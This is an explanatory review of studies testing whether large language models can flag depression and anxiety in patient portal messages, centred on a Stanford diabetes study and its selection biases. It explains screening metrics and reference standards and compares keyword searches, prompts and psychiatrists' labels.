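# How reliably large language models flag depression and anxiety in patient messages, compared with psychiatrists

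## What is being flagged, and how errors are counted

A portal message is free text that a patient sends through a patient portal, the clinic's secure website or app, to the people who treat them. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that writes text in response to text, after being trained on very large amounts of it. Over the past few years, researchers have tested whether these models can pick out portal messages that suggest depression or anxiety, so that someone at the clinic looks further. Picking out a message in this way is called flagging it, and a flag is not a diagnosis. Whether a flag counts as correct depends on what the researchers took as the right answer, which differs a good deal between tests.

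### Who writes and who reads

Richwine (2025), in *Individuals' Access and Use of Patient Portals and Smartphone Health Apps, 2024*, reports from a national survey that 65% of US adults had opened an online medical record or patient portal in the previous year. The share was 69% among people with a chronic condition and 76% among people with a recent cancer diagnosis.

A program that searches patient messages can find distress only in people who send them, and many don't. Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language*, studied 795,170 people who had a primary care visit in 2021 at Mass General Brigham, a large hospital network in Massachusetts. About 43% of them sent at least one message, for a total of about 3.5 million messages. Among patients who preferred Spanish, 17% sent at least one.

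Most of what patients send is practical. Liu, Waselewski and colleagues (2025), in *Use of and Medical Decision-Making in Portal Messages*, counted 51,160 message threads from 7,653 people with type 2 diabetes in one year. They closely read the 941 threads that the clinic had billed for, and nearly two thirds contained a question about medication. More than half also contained the patient's own account of how they felt. One patient described a fluttering heart, breathlessness and tiredness and asked whether to go to hospital. In another thread, anxiety and stress had made it impossible for a patient to work, and the clinician advised them to find a psychiatrist and a therapist.

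The doctor a patient writes to is often not the first to see the message. At Mass General Brigham, nurses, medical assistants and administrative staff usually screen messages and either answer them or pass them on. The primary care doctor replied in about a third of the threads started by White patients and about a quarter of those started by Hispanic patients. In the cancer clinic described in *The Effects of an Online Patient Portal* (2025), one nurse reads, sorts and answers all the messages. So the first person to see a flag will rarely be a psychiatrist and may have no clinical training.

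### Common, and often missed

Depression and anxiety are common among the people who use portals most. *Prevalence and patterns of psychiatric comorbidities in type 2 diabetes mellitus* (2026) reports a pooled depression prevalence of 19% in people with type 2 diabetes, from eight studies. Kumar and Banerjee (2026), in *Bridging Cardiac and Mental Health*, put depression at about 20.8% among people with cardiovascular disease, compared with roughly 7% in the general population. Amiri (2024), in *The prevalence of anxiety symptoms/disorders in cancer patients*, pooled 84 studies and found anxiety in 23% of patients.

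Clinics miss many of these people. Kumar and Banerjee describe a study of 1,170 patients with coronary heart disease. Staff had screened 74% of them at least once but recorded a positive result in only 2.5%. When researchers ran the screening themselves, between 15% and 40% of patients screened positive. Patients may not recognise what is wrong or may not want to raise it, and clinicians have little time and often little psychiatric training.

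Depression and chronic illness also share symptoms. Kumar and Banerjee summarise the criteria for major depression in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which requires five or more symptoms nearly every day for at least two weeks, with significant impairment of daily functioning. One of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. The others may include poor sleep, changed appetite and fatigue, and heart failure can cause all three. Angeli, Armillotta and colleagues (2026), in *The Dangerous Liaison Between Depression and Cardiovascular Disease*, think this overlap probably partly explains why depression goes unrecognised in heart failure. People with diabetes also lose energy and sleep badly, and cancer treatment can cause similar symptoms.

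Because physical and psychiatric symptoms overlap, a cardiologist who attributes a patient's exhaustion to the heart may miss depression, while a reader who takes every mention of exhaustion as depression will raise false alarms. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, call this confusion "somatic confounding". It made up a small share of the clear errors in their test.

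Questionnaires have the same weakness. The PHQ-9, the most widely used depression questionnaire in primary care, has nine items that follow the DSM symptoms. Patients score each from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more usually counts as positive. A patient whose heart failure disrupts sleep, appetite and energy nearly every day scores 9 on those items alone. One more point for trouble concentrating after a bad night makes the result positive, even if the patient has no low mood. Another questionnaire, the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, leaves out bodily symptoms.

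### Four meanings of "positive"

In an invented example, a man with heart failure writes to his clinic: "Since you raised the water pill I'm up four times a night and worn out all day. I've stopped going to the rehab classes, I don't really see the point any more." Asking whether this message is positive for depression could mean at least four things.

The patient mentions tiredness and broken sleep, which a keyword search would find, but the water pill explains both. Words such as "worry" and "stress" turn up just as easily in a message about a late test result.

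Whether the message warrants further assessment is a judgement about what the clinic should do next. A nurse who reads the last sentence might well decide that someone should call him. *Optimizing large language models for detecting symptoms of depression/anxiety* (Kim, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used this sense at Stanford, where a psychiatrist confirmed a "yes" label if the patient seemed to need further assessment. A "yes" for this message can be correct even if the call shows that the classes were just dull.

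The clinic might instead send him a questionnaire, either the PHQ-9 or the shorter PHQ-4, which has two items on depression and two on anxiety. A score above a cutoff counts as a positive result. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, point out that the cutoffs are deliberately low so that screening misses few people who may have depression. Questionnaires also leave out questions an interviewer would ask, such as how much the symptoms impair the person's life and whether another illness accounts for them.

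A diagnostic interview settles those points. Researchers usually use the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), in which an experienced diagnostician works through the criteria, rephrases questions, probes the answers and uses clinical judgement. A diagnosis code in a medical record is a weaker substitute because it may not be based on such an interview.

Questionnaires give much higher rates of depression than interviews. Levis and colleagues gathered 44 studies in which 9,242 people had both completed the PHQ-9 and been interviewed with the SCID. At the usual PHQ-9 cutoff, 24.6% were positive, while 12.1% had major depression according to the interview. Raising the cutoff to 14 brought the averages close together, but in any single new study the two figures could still differ by about 14 percentage points. This difference helps explain why published prevalence figures vary so much.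 For type 2 diabetes, *Pooled prevalence of anxiety and depressive symptoms among adults* (2026) gives 42% for depression, more than twice the 19% above. The difference also affects estimates of missed cases. In the medical outpatient department that *Prevalence of Undiagnosed Depression and Its Sociodemographic and Clinical Correlates* (2025) covers, 35.7% of patients scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, and 44.8% of those had no earlier diagnosis. An interviewer would probably have found depression in only some of them.

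The same flag on the man with the water pill could therefore be correct if judged by a psychiatrist's reading of his message and a false alarm if judged by an interview. Researchers call the label they treat as correct the reference standard, and a model's score can't be interpreted without knowing which standard was used.

### How a model flags a message

The researcher gives the model an instruction, followed by the text of the patient's message. The instruction might be to decide whether the patient seems to need further assessment for depression or anxiety, and to answer only yes or no. The researcher's software records a "yes" as a flag. For the man with the water pill, a good answer would presumably be yes, more because of the rehab classes than because of the tiredness.

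In zero-shot prompting, the model receives only an instruction and the message to be judged. In few-shot prompting, the researcher also includes some labelled examples before the message. Kim, Ma and colleagues tried two to twelve examples, half positive and half negative, each with a psychiatrist's reasoning attached. Neither method retrains the model.

The wording of the instruction determines which of the four meanings the model uses. A model told to report any sign of low mood will flag more messages than one told to require evidence of impairment. Kim, Son and colleagues, who worked with interview transcripts, told their models to score low whenever the evidence on a symptom's frequency, duration or effect was unclear. Like a questionnaire's cutoff, such wording can determine whether doubtful cases are flagged.

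### Counting the errors

Take 100 messages, of which a psychiatrist has labelled 20 positive, and a model that flags 24. All the numbers are invented.

| | Psychiatrist: positive | Psychiatrist: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Model does not flag | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of all messages that are truly positive, here 20 in 100, or 20%.

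Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of truly positive messages that the model flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The other four are missed cases. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right, here 16 of 24, or 67%. The other eight flags, one in three, are false alarms. Specificity is the share of truly negative messages that the model does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. The false-positive rate is one minus specificity, here 10%.

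Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to mix up because both depend on the same eight false positives. Precision is the share of the 24 flags that were correct (16 of 24), and the false-positive rate is the share of the 80 negatives that were wrongly flagged (8 of 80). When true cases are rare, most of a model's flags can be false alarms even if its specificity is excellent.

The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

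F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is 0.73 in this example. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two values. A model with perfect precision that found only one case in ten would have an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18. F1 leaves out the 72 messages the model correctly did not flag, and it gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight, which few clinicians would do. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can make a model look better than it is. It is 88% in this example, but a model that never flagged anything would score 80%.

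One formula ties the measures together. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, use it to correct survey figures:

share flagged = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

In the invented example, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24, which matches the 24 flags in the table. The formula also works for questionnaires. Köse and colleagues cite a sensitivity and a specificity of 85% each for the PHQ-9 at the usual cutoff, measured against interviews. With a true prevalence of 12.1%, the formula predicts that 23.5% of people will score positive, close to the 24.6% that Levis and colleagues observed. Ordinary screening error can therefore nearly double the apparent number of depressed patients. A model that agreed perfectly with the PHQ-9 would make all the same mistakes.

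### What the psychiatrist is there to do

"Compared with psychiatrists" can describe quite different experiments. In many of them, the psychiatrist's judgments are treated as the correct answers. In a Stanford study, a researcher sorted the messages, a psychiatrist confirmed the labels, and the models were scored on how often they reproduced those labels. This design cannot show that a model is as good as a psychiatrist, let alone better, because the psychiatrist scores 100% by definition and any mistake in the labels counts against the model.

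To test whether a model does as well as clinicians, researchers have to score both against ratings made by someone else. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) did this with three simulated psychiatric interviews. A panel of three experts set the correct rating for each of 100 symptoms and signs. Then 108 clinicians rated the interviews from video, and ten models rated them from transcripts. The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, matched the panel on 72% of ratings, while the clinicians averaged 68%. However, 71% of the clinicians were doctors still in training, and the patient was an actor. The study also doesn't directly measure how well models or clinicians would assess a short patient message, such as one about a water pill.

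Psychiatrists can also review disagreements between a model and the original rater. In the Korean cancer study, psychiatrists' ratings served as the answer key. One psychiatrist then reviewed the cases where a model and the original rater disagreed about whether a symptom was clinically significant. With the model's name hidden, the psychiatrist decided whether the model had overrated the symptom, the model had underrated it, or the passage was too ambiguous to judge. This kind of review can show what mistakes a model makes and how many of its apparent mistakes should count as errors. It cannot catch errors that the model and rater share, because nobody reviews the cases on which they agree. The reviewing psychiatrist also saw the model's written reasons, and a fluent explanation may sometimes make a wrong rating seem right.

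## Diabetes patients' messages at Stanford, checked by a psychiatrist

The Stanford study is one of the most direct tests of language models against a psychiatrist's judgement of portal messages. Kim, Ma and colleagues gave five models 606 real messages from people with diabetes, asked for a yes or no on each one, and scored the answers against labels that a psychiatrist had confirmed. The best model reached an F1 of 0.93. The value of that score depends a good deal on how the team assembled the messages.

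### Choosing the messages

The messages came from Stanford Health Care and 22 affiliated centres in California. Patients with a diagnosis code for diabetes had sent them to internal medicine, family medicine and primary care clinics to ask for medical advice. The team took six months of messages, from October 2023 to April 2024, removed identifying details and put them in random order.

The researchers also needed to know which words these patients use when they write about low mood or worry. They ran a topic model on messages from patients whose records showed depression or anxiety as well as diabetes. A topic model groups texts of similar meaning and picks out the words most typical of each group. The researchers added words that appeared in the same groups as "depression" or "anxiety" to a keyword list. Kim and colleagues give "mood", "worry", "panic" and "stress" as examples.

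For the positive half, health researcher Jiyeong Kim then read messages from patients with a recorded diagnosis of depression or anxiety and gave a provisional yes to those with at least one keyword and a negative tone. Carolyn Rodriguez, an experienced psychiatrist, confirmed the yes if the patient seemed to need further assessment. For the negative half, Kim read messages from diabetes patients with neither diagnosis and gave a provisional no to those with no keyword and a neutral or positive tone. Rodriguez confirmed the no if the patient needed no further assessment.

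The test included only messages on which the two agreed, 306 positive and 300 negative. An earlier version of the paper, *Optimizing Large Language Models for Detecting Symptoms of Comorbid Depression or Anxiety* (2025), gives 305 positive and 301 negative. The scores are the same in both versions, and a single message can change a score by at most about 0.003.

By this description, Rodriguez reviewed messages that already had a provisional label. A psychiatrist who knows that a colleague has flagged a message may be more likely to flag it than one who doesn't know. The agreement between Kim and Rodriguez is therefore weak evidence of how often two independent readers would agree.

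### Five models without examples

Kim and colleagues call three of the models knowledge models: Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, 8B and 405B (the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers inside the model, in billions). The other two, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. All five date from July 2024 to January 2025. By the end of 2026 they are old, and their successors may score differently.

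These are the zero-shot results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the paper's text gives them. A tilde marks values calculated from the other scores and the 306-to-300 split.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | ~0.91 | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.93 (0.91–0.95) | 0.93 (0.91–0.95) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ~0.83 to 0.91 | ~0.90 or more | 0.91 (0.88–0.93) | 0.90 (0.88–0.93) |
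| DeepSeek R1 | 0.99 (0.97–1.00) | 0.84 (0.79–0.88) | 0.90 (0.88–0.93) | 0.91 (0.89–0.93) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | ~0.89 or more | ~0.77 to 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| OpenAI o1 | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) | 0.68 (0.62–0.73) | 0.81 | ~0.84 |

The team calculated the intervals by rescoring the models on 1,000 random resamples of the 606 messages. They show how much the scores might have shifted if the set had happened to include slightly different messages. They don't account for wrong labels or for how the team selected the messages. Even without those sources of error, the F1 intervals of the top three models overlap, so their order is not settled.

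The differences in recall are much larger than chance would produce. Llama 405B missed about 15 of the 306 positive messages and wrongly flagged about 27 of the 300 negatives. o1 missed about 98 positives and wrongly flagged at most one negative, while DeepSeek R1 missed about 50 and wrongly flagged about three. A clinic that compared Llama 405B and DeepSeek R1 on F1 alone, 0.93 against 0.90, would overlook that DeepSeek R1 missed more than three times as many positive messages and Llama 405B raised about nine times as many false alarms.

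Part of this may come from how high each model tends to score everyone, rather than from how well it understands the messages. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 freely downloadable models read interviews with 189 people and fill in the PHQ-8, an eight-question version of the PHQ-9, on each person's behalf. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, were almost equally good at ranking participants from less to more depressed, but Mistral gave higher scores overall. Among 100 people, 30 of whom had screened positive on their own questionnaire, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. When Lin used the questionnaires of 40 participants to reset each model's cutoff, average accuracy on the remaining participants rose from 61% to 75%.

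The Stanford models answered only yes or no, so clinics had no score cutoff to adjust. If o1 was too strict, the obvious fix was to change the prompt.

### What changes to the prompt did

The team first tried adding two to twelve examples to the prompt. This raised precision and lowered recall in all three knowledge models. Two to four examples were enough to bring each model, including the small Llama 8B, to 99% precision. Gemini's F1 score rose only from 0.87 to 0.89 with twelve examples, and the other models' scores barely improved.

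Recall could drop sharply when the model was given examples. In one of the settings with examples, Gemini's F1 was only 0.73. If its precision there was 0.99, it found about 58% of the positive messages. It is not obvious why examples would make a model stricter. Half of them were negatives with a psychiatrist's explanation of why the patient needed no assessment, and a model given a few such explanations may apply similar reasoning to other messages.

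The psychiatrist persona prompt addressed the model as "Dr. GPT", a professional psychiatrist, and said the person asking was also a hospital psychiatrist. It gave firm instructions and told the model to take its time and think step by step. Without examples, this prompt made most of the models worse. F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.87 for Llama 405B, from 0.91 to 0.88 for Llama 8B and from 0.90 to 0.87 for DeepSeek R1, while Gemini's rose from 0.87 to 0.90. With examples, the persona mostly helped, raising F1 by up to 0.09. The largest gain was Gemini's, from 0.73 to 0.82, which was still below the 0.87 it scored with no examples and no persona.

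Because the persona combined four changes, nobody can tell from these results whether the role itself had any effect. Lin tested the role separately and found that telling the model it was an experienced psychiatrist, with the rest of the task unchanged, altered only about 7% of decisions, fewer than any other change of wording in that test. The step-by-step instruction or the firm tone may therefore have mattered more at Stanford than the role.

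### A questionnaire about two weeks, answered from one message

In the most ambitious prompt, the models had to apply the PHQ-4. They had to rate each message from 0 to 3 on lack of interest, hopelessness, nervousness and worrying, then add up the ratings. A total of 6 or more counted as a yes.

The standard PHQ-4 asks how often the person has been bothered by each problem over the last two weeks. In the University of California's *PHQ-4* (2025), 0 means not at all, 1 several days, 2 more than half the days and 3 nearly every day. Because a single message seldom says how often a symptom occurs, Kim and colleagues changed the scale so that 0 still meant "not at all" but 3 meant "most likely". The model was then estimating how probable a symptom was, but the cutoff of 6 came from the original form, which measures how often symptoms occur.

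Adding up probabilities against that cutoff has odd effects. The man with the water pill from the previous section has stopped going to his rehab classes and doesn't see the point any more. A model could reasonably give him some points for little interest and some for hopelessness, but he writes nothing about nerves or worry, so he reaches 6 only if he gets the full 3 points on both. Another patient whose message hints at all four problems without clearly showing any could get 2 points on each and score 8.

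The cutoff is strict even when patients fill in the form themselves. *The Four-Item Patient Health Questionnaire for Anxiety and Depression*, a reference page from the American rehabilitation hospital Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, reports results for 2,852 patients about to have surgery. A score of 6 or more identified only 51.5% of those whom a longer questionnaire showed to be in distress, with a specificity of 94.5%. A cutoff of 4 identified about 80% of them, with a specificity of about 80%. A score of 3 on either the two depression questions or the two anxiety questions also counts as a positive screen, so someone who is depressed but not anxious can easily screen positive for depression with a total below 6.

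All five models did worse with the PHQ-4 than with a plain yes or no, probably because they found far fewer cases. With the PHQ-4, F1 was 0.87 for Llama 405B, 0.83 for Gemini and 0.82 for Llama 8B. It fell sharply for the reasoning models, from 0.81 to 0.61 for o1 and from 0.90 to 0.51 for DeepSeek R1. The three knowledge models kept an accuracy of 85% or more. For Llama 8B, an F1 of 0.82 fits that accuracy only if nearly all its flags were right and its recall had dropped to about 0.7. If DeepSeek R1 also kept its near-perfect precision, an F1 of 0.51 means that it found only about a third of the positive messages.

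Kim and colleagues conclude that knowledge models suit this kind of task better. Another possible explanation is that the reasoning models took the task more literally and scored anything the message left out as 0. In an experiment by Lin, telling models to rate any symptom the participant had not mentioned as absent lowered the typical share of people they flagged by 27 percentage points, and the share fell in 10 of the 11 models. Those models were reading whole interviews, whereas portal messages are much shorter and so leave out more.

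Kim and colleagues also see the PHQ-4 results as progress, since an earlier test on social media posts had found accuracies of only 39.6% to 65.6%. That comparison favours the Stanford models, because the earlier test asked for one of four levels of severity, which a random guess gets right about a quarter of the time, while the Stanford team scored only the final yes or no, which a random guess gets right half the time. The models' individual ratings for interest, hopelessness, nervousness and worry could not be checked, because nobody had labelled the 606 messages for them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no labels may have favoured the yes-or-no prompt.

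### A keyword search would get every message right

The larger problem is how the messages were selected. As Kim and colleagues describe it, every positive message contains at least one word from the keyword list and no negative message contains any. A program that flagged every message containing a listed word, without interpreting the text, would therefore label all 606 correctly. Its precision and recall would both be 1.00, better than any of the five models.

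The models can still be useful, but this changes what a clinic can conclude from the score of 0.93. Kim and colleagues compare the models with one another but not with a word search, so their results can't show what a language model adds to a list of words, which is cheaper and easier to check. The team promised to put the messages online, and anyone with the messages and the list could run the comparison in minutes.

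The selection also removed the messages on which a model might have proved its worth:

| | Negative tone | Neutral or positive tone |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a keyword | Positive half, if the patient has a diagnosis and the psychiatrist agrees | Left out |
| Contains no keyword | Left out | Negative half, if the patient has no diagnosis and the psychiatrist agrees |

The man with the water pill would fall into the bottom left cell. His message contains none of the four example keywords, so it could not have entered the test as a positive, and its gloomy tone would have kept it out of the negatives. The test would also exclude an invented patient who writes, "I'm really worried I'll run out of insulin before the holiday, please send it today." If her record shows anxiety, her message gets a provisional yes under Kim's rule, the psychiatrist presumably disagrees, and the message is dropped.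 If her record shows nothing, the word "worried" keeps her message out of the negative half. Clinics get messages like these all the time, and a keyword search is bad at telling them apart from real distress.

The errors show that the models did more than match keywords. o1 did not flag 98 messages that contained a keyword and had a negative tone. Llama 405B flagged about 27 (9%) of the messages that contained no keyword, had a neutral or positive tone and came from patients with no diagnosis. These must be among the easiest negatives to classify, so its false-positive rate on ordinary messages, some of them worried or cross, would probably be higher. Most models raised false alarms much more often on 39 difficult messages that the same team tested separately.

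Other tests suggest that language models do lean on telltale words, including one of the models from the Stanford study. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection*, gave five small models 3,132 tweets. Half were from people whom expert readers had judged depressed. "Depression" or a related word appeared in 73% of the depressed tweets and in 22% of the others. The authors then looked at the 1,082 hardest tweets, on which every model had got at least one detail wrong, and counted Llama 3.1 8B's errors with and without such words:

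| Tweet | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly passed over |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions depression | 56% | 10% |
| Does not mention it | 32% | 33% |

The word made the model more likely to answer yes, and its absence made a no more likely. This lowers accuracy on tweets, where the presence of the word often doesn't match the right answer. In the Stanford set the two always match, so the same tendency would only have helped.

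Researchers can measure the effect by masking the words and testing again. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) tested a system that sorts Reddit posts by condition. Names of conditions appeared in 45% of the posts, and masking them lowered the system's average F1 across conditions from 0.85 to 0.75. In *MATCHA* (2026), a similar test on Chinese social media posts, most of the loss also came from removing the names of disorders. Both tests used posts from communities where people discuss their diagnoses openly, and the Reddit system was trained on labelled posts, from which it could have learned the vocabulary. The effect may be smaller for a model without such training. Masking the keywords in the 306 positive messages would show how large the effect is in the Stanford set.

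### Clear cases from two separate groups

Medical researchers have known for decades that a test looks more accurate when a study recruits sick and healthy people separately. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the comparison group "the healthiest of the healthy". Leaving out complicated cases has a similar effect. They give the example of emergency doctors using ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg. When researchers enrolled every eligible patient in turn, the doctors found 70% of the clots, with a specificity of 89%. Studies that selected patients in other ways reported that doctors found all the clots, with specificities between 92% and 100%.

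The Stanford team took its positive and negative messages from different patients and dropped every message on which the two readers disagreed.

How much this inflates a result varies. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, examined 487 studies of medical tests using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people who have the condition divided by the odds in people who don't. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy people had odds ratios 4.9 times as high as other studies, though the confidence interval of 0.6 to 37.3 is consistent with no effect. An earlier review of 184 studies, which Pavlou and colleagues cite, estimated the factor at 3.0, with a much narrower interval of 2.0 to 4.5.

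These factors give a rough idea of how far the Stanford results might drop. Llama 405B's odds ratio on the 606 messages is about 196, equivalent to recall and specificity of 93% each. Dividing the odds ratio by 3.0 lowers both to about 89%, and dividing it by 4.9 lowers them to about 86%. The true loss could well be larger, because the factors are averages over ordinary medical tests, where patients weren't filtered by the signs the test looks for, and the keyword rule at Stanford comes close to doing that.

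Building a test this way is practical because random sampling may yield too few positives to measure recall well. If one message in fifty were positive, 606 random messages would contain only about twelve positives. Pavlou and colleagues note that developers of medical AI still usually begin with separate groups because it is convenient and makes the right answers easier to establish. It would have been better to choose negatives containing the same keywords as the positives, as the team did for 25 of the 39 difficult messages. The precision figures also apply only to a set in which half the messages are positive. The same model's precision will be lower in a clinic's inbox, where far fewer messages are positive.

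*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a larger group, 555 people whom nobody had sorted by how clear their symptoms were. They talked about stressful experiences with interviewers who did not ask about psychiatric symptoms. Each participant also had a structured diagnostic interview, which supplied the labels. Five models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, read the transcripts without being given examples, and their accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.86. GPT-4.1 Mini reached 0.86 on depression, but only 14.6% of the participants had major depression, so a program that never flagged anyone would have scored 0.85. On anxiety disorders, the best model scored 0.72, and never flagging anyone would have scored 0.73.

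Selection explains only part of the gap between these results and Stanford's. Zhu and colleagues asked for a diagnosis, which is harder than deciding whether someone needs a closer look, and their participants had no particular reason to bring up their symptoms. But patients sending portal messages don't have much reason to either. They write to a diabetes clinic about insulin and appointments, and their distress comes up indirectly.

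Zhu and colleagues also read the explanations that GPT-4.1 Mini wrote before each answer. When the model missed someone with an anxiety disorder or post-traumatic stress, its explanation often listed the symptoms and then mentioned that the person was coping, had support or was still functioning. A model's explanation may not be the real reason for its answer. But patients who write to a clinic often add that they are managing, which may be one reason o1 missed so many messages that a psychiatrist would have followed up.

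All 306 positive messages came from patients whose records already showed depression or anxiety. A flag is most useful for patients nobody has diagnosed, but their messages could enter this test only as negatives. Diagnosed patients have also had time to learn clinical vocabulary, so they may write about panic attacks where an undiagnosed patient would write about a racing heart. The keyword list came from the diagnosed patients' messages.

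### One label for two conditions, and no human score

Kim and colleagues did not try to separate depression from anxiety, because a message usually contains too little about the patient's history. That is sensible for deciding whether to call someone, but a model that caught nearly all anxious messages and missed many depressed ones could have the same recall as one that was equally good at both. This is a realistic concern because anxiety may be easier to recognise from words alone. In the Reddit test, a simple program that counted words scored 0.79 on anxiety and only 0.57 on depression.

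The label is also ambiguous because the paper describes a positive message as one in which symptoms are present, but the psychiatrist judged whether the patient seemed to need further assessment. These two criteria can give different answers, especially for patients who already have a diagnosis. For example, someone whose depression is under treatment may mention a bad week and need no new assessment. A model that correctly applies one criterion will therefore sometimes be wrong by the other.

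The study didn't compare the models with clinicians. Rodriguez confirmed the labels, but no nurse, primary care doctor or second psychiatrist read the 606 messages without seeing the labels. The most useful comparison would have been with the nurses and assistants who sort these messages now. With a recall of 0.68 and hardly any false alarms, o1 would be a clear improvement if they catch half of the positive messages, but it would add little if they already catch nine in ten. In that case, only the models that flag messages most readily would be worth considering.

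### The authors' case, and their reservations

Kim and colleagues reasonably argue that their results should be taken seriously because the messages are real. Most earlier tests used vignettes, which are short cases invented by clinicians, and the paper cites a review that found patient data in only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care. Vignettes tend to be tidier than patients' own messages. The selection of the Stanford messages made them easier to classify, but their text was unchanged, so a model still had to handle whatever else the patient had written.

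They also point out that the models did this without training for the task. Earlier work had found that language models given no examples were poor at judging mental health from text. If a general model with a plain instruction can reach an F1 above 0.9, a hospital without specialist staff could try it. The small model matters most for such a hospital, because Llama 8B scored within 0.02 of a model fifty times its size and can run on the hospital's own computers, which costs less and keeps patients' messages on site.

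The small models reached 99% precision only with examples in the prompt, and the examples lowered their recall. Running a model locally can also change its answers. Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size, both in its full form and in a compressed version with different software, as a hospital with modest hardware might use. With everything else the same, a median of 21% of the screening decisions changed. The Stanford team ran its models through the hospital's secure connections, so a clinic that sets up its own compressed copy would have to test it again.

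Kim and colleagues favour high precision because they think too many false alarms would discourage clinicians from using the tool. Tiredness and poor sleep are common in diabetes, so false alarms are a real risk. But their two most precise models missed 16% and 32% of the patients the psychiatrist thought needed a closer look. The study was not designed to show which error is worse. That depends on what a follow-up call costs and what else the clinic does to find these patients.

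The researchers note that the messages come from a single academic medical centre, although its affiliated clinics are spread across California and the patients resemble the general population. Some messages may also have been written by carers. Because the models were inconsistent on the difficult messages, the researchers think they should not go straight into clinical use. They propose a pilot that would record how many cases the models find, what they cost to run, and what clinicians and patients think of them. They also want clinics to decide beforehand who will respond to messages that mention suicide, and how quickly.

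## Thirty-nine messages that needed two psychiatrists

Keywords always matched the labels in the 606-message test, so its scores could not show whether the models had understood what patients meant. Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment on 39 difficult messages to see whether a model could follow the whole message without relying on keywords.

### How the psychiatrists chose them

A second psychiatrist, Peter van Roessel, joined Carolyn Rodriguez for this test. Fourteen of the messages are positives that the two had to discuss before labeling them. Sometimes the symptoms might have had another cause, and sometimes the patient showed what the paper calls "proxy symptoms", such as demoralization or anticipatory anxiety (dread of something still to come). A message counted as positive if both psychiatrists agreed that they would flag the patient for further assessment.

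The other 25 messages are negatives. Each contains at least one mental-health keyword, but both psychiatrists judged it neither depressive nor anxious.

The positives were hard for psychiatrists, but the negatives may have been hard only for software that reacts to words. Rodriguez and van Roessel may have settled some of the negatives in seconds. The labels also use slightly different criteria. A positive means that the patient needs a closer look, while a negative means that the message shows no depression or anxiety, so a demoralized patient who isn't depressed could fit either.

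### Four in 25, or ten and more

Kim and colleagues reused both sizes of Llama 3.1, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 from the first experiment. They added two reasoning models from January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini Pro 2.0 Thinking, because they expected reasoning models to do better on hard cases. All six models date from July 2024 to January 2025. The researchers gave them no examples and this time required reasons for each answer.

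DeepSeek R1 reached an F1 of 0.84 and an accuracy of 0.87. The other five models had F1 scores between 0.52 and 0.70. Four of the six had a recall above 0.9, and four had a precision between 0.43 and 0.58, though not the same four. DeepSeek R1's scores fit only one set of counts, in which it found 13 of the 14 positives and flagged 4 of the 25 negatives, for a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.76.

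The other counts in this table also follow from the published scores:

| | Positives found (of 14) | Negatives flagged (of 25) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 13 | 4 | 0.84 |
| Three other models with recall above 0.9 | 13 or 14 | 10 or more | 0.70 at most |
| A program that flags every message | 14 | 25 | 0.53 |

At the lowest precision in the published range, a model with recall above 0.9 would have flagged 17 or 18 of the negative messages. These models therefore raised false alarms on between 40% and about 70% of the negative messages. The weakest of the six had an F1 of 0.52, no better than a program that flags every message.

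A keyword search would have flagged all 25 negatives, and its F1 would have been at most 0.53. Most of the models scored higher, so they were doing more than matching keywords, but they still flagged many ordinary worries as clinical.

### The errors change direction

A clinic could not have predicted from the first experiment which model would still perform well on the difficult messages in the second. DeepSeek R1 missed about 16% of the positives and wrongly flagged about 1% of the negatives in the first experiment, then missed 7% and wrongly flagged 16% in the second. In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 405B had the best F1, 0.93, and o1 wrongly flagged at most one of the 300 easy negatives, but neither had an F1 above 0.70 in the second.

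Positives made up half of the first set and 36% of the second, which lowers precision even if a model's error rates stay the same. If Llama 405B had kept its error rates from the first set, its precision would have fallen only from about 0.91 to 0.86.

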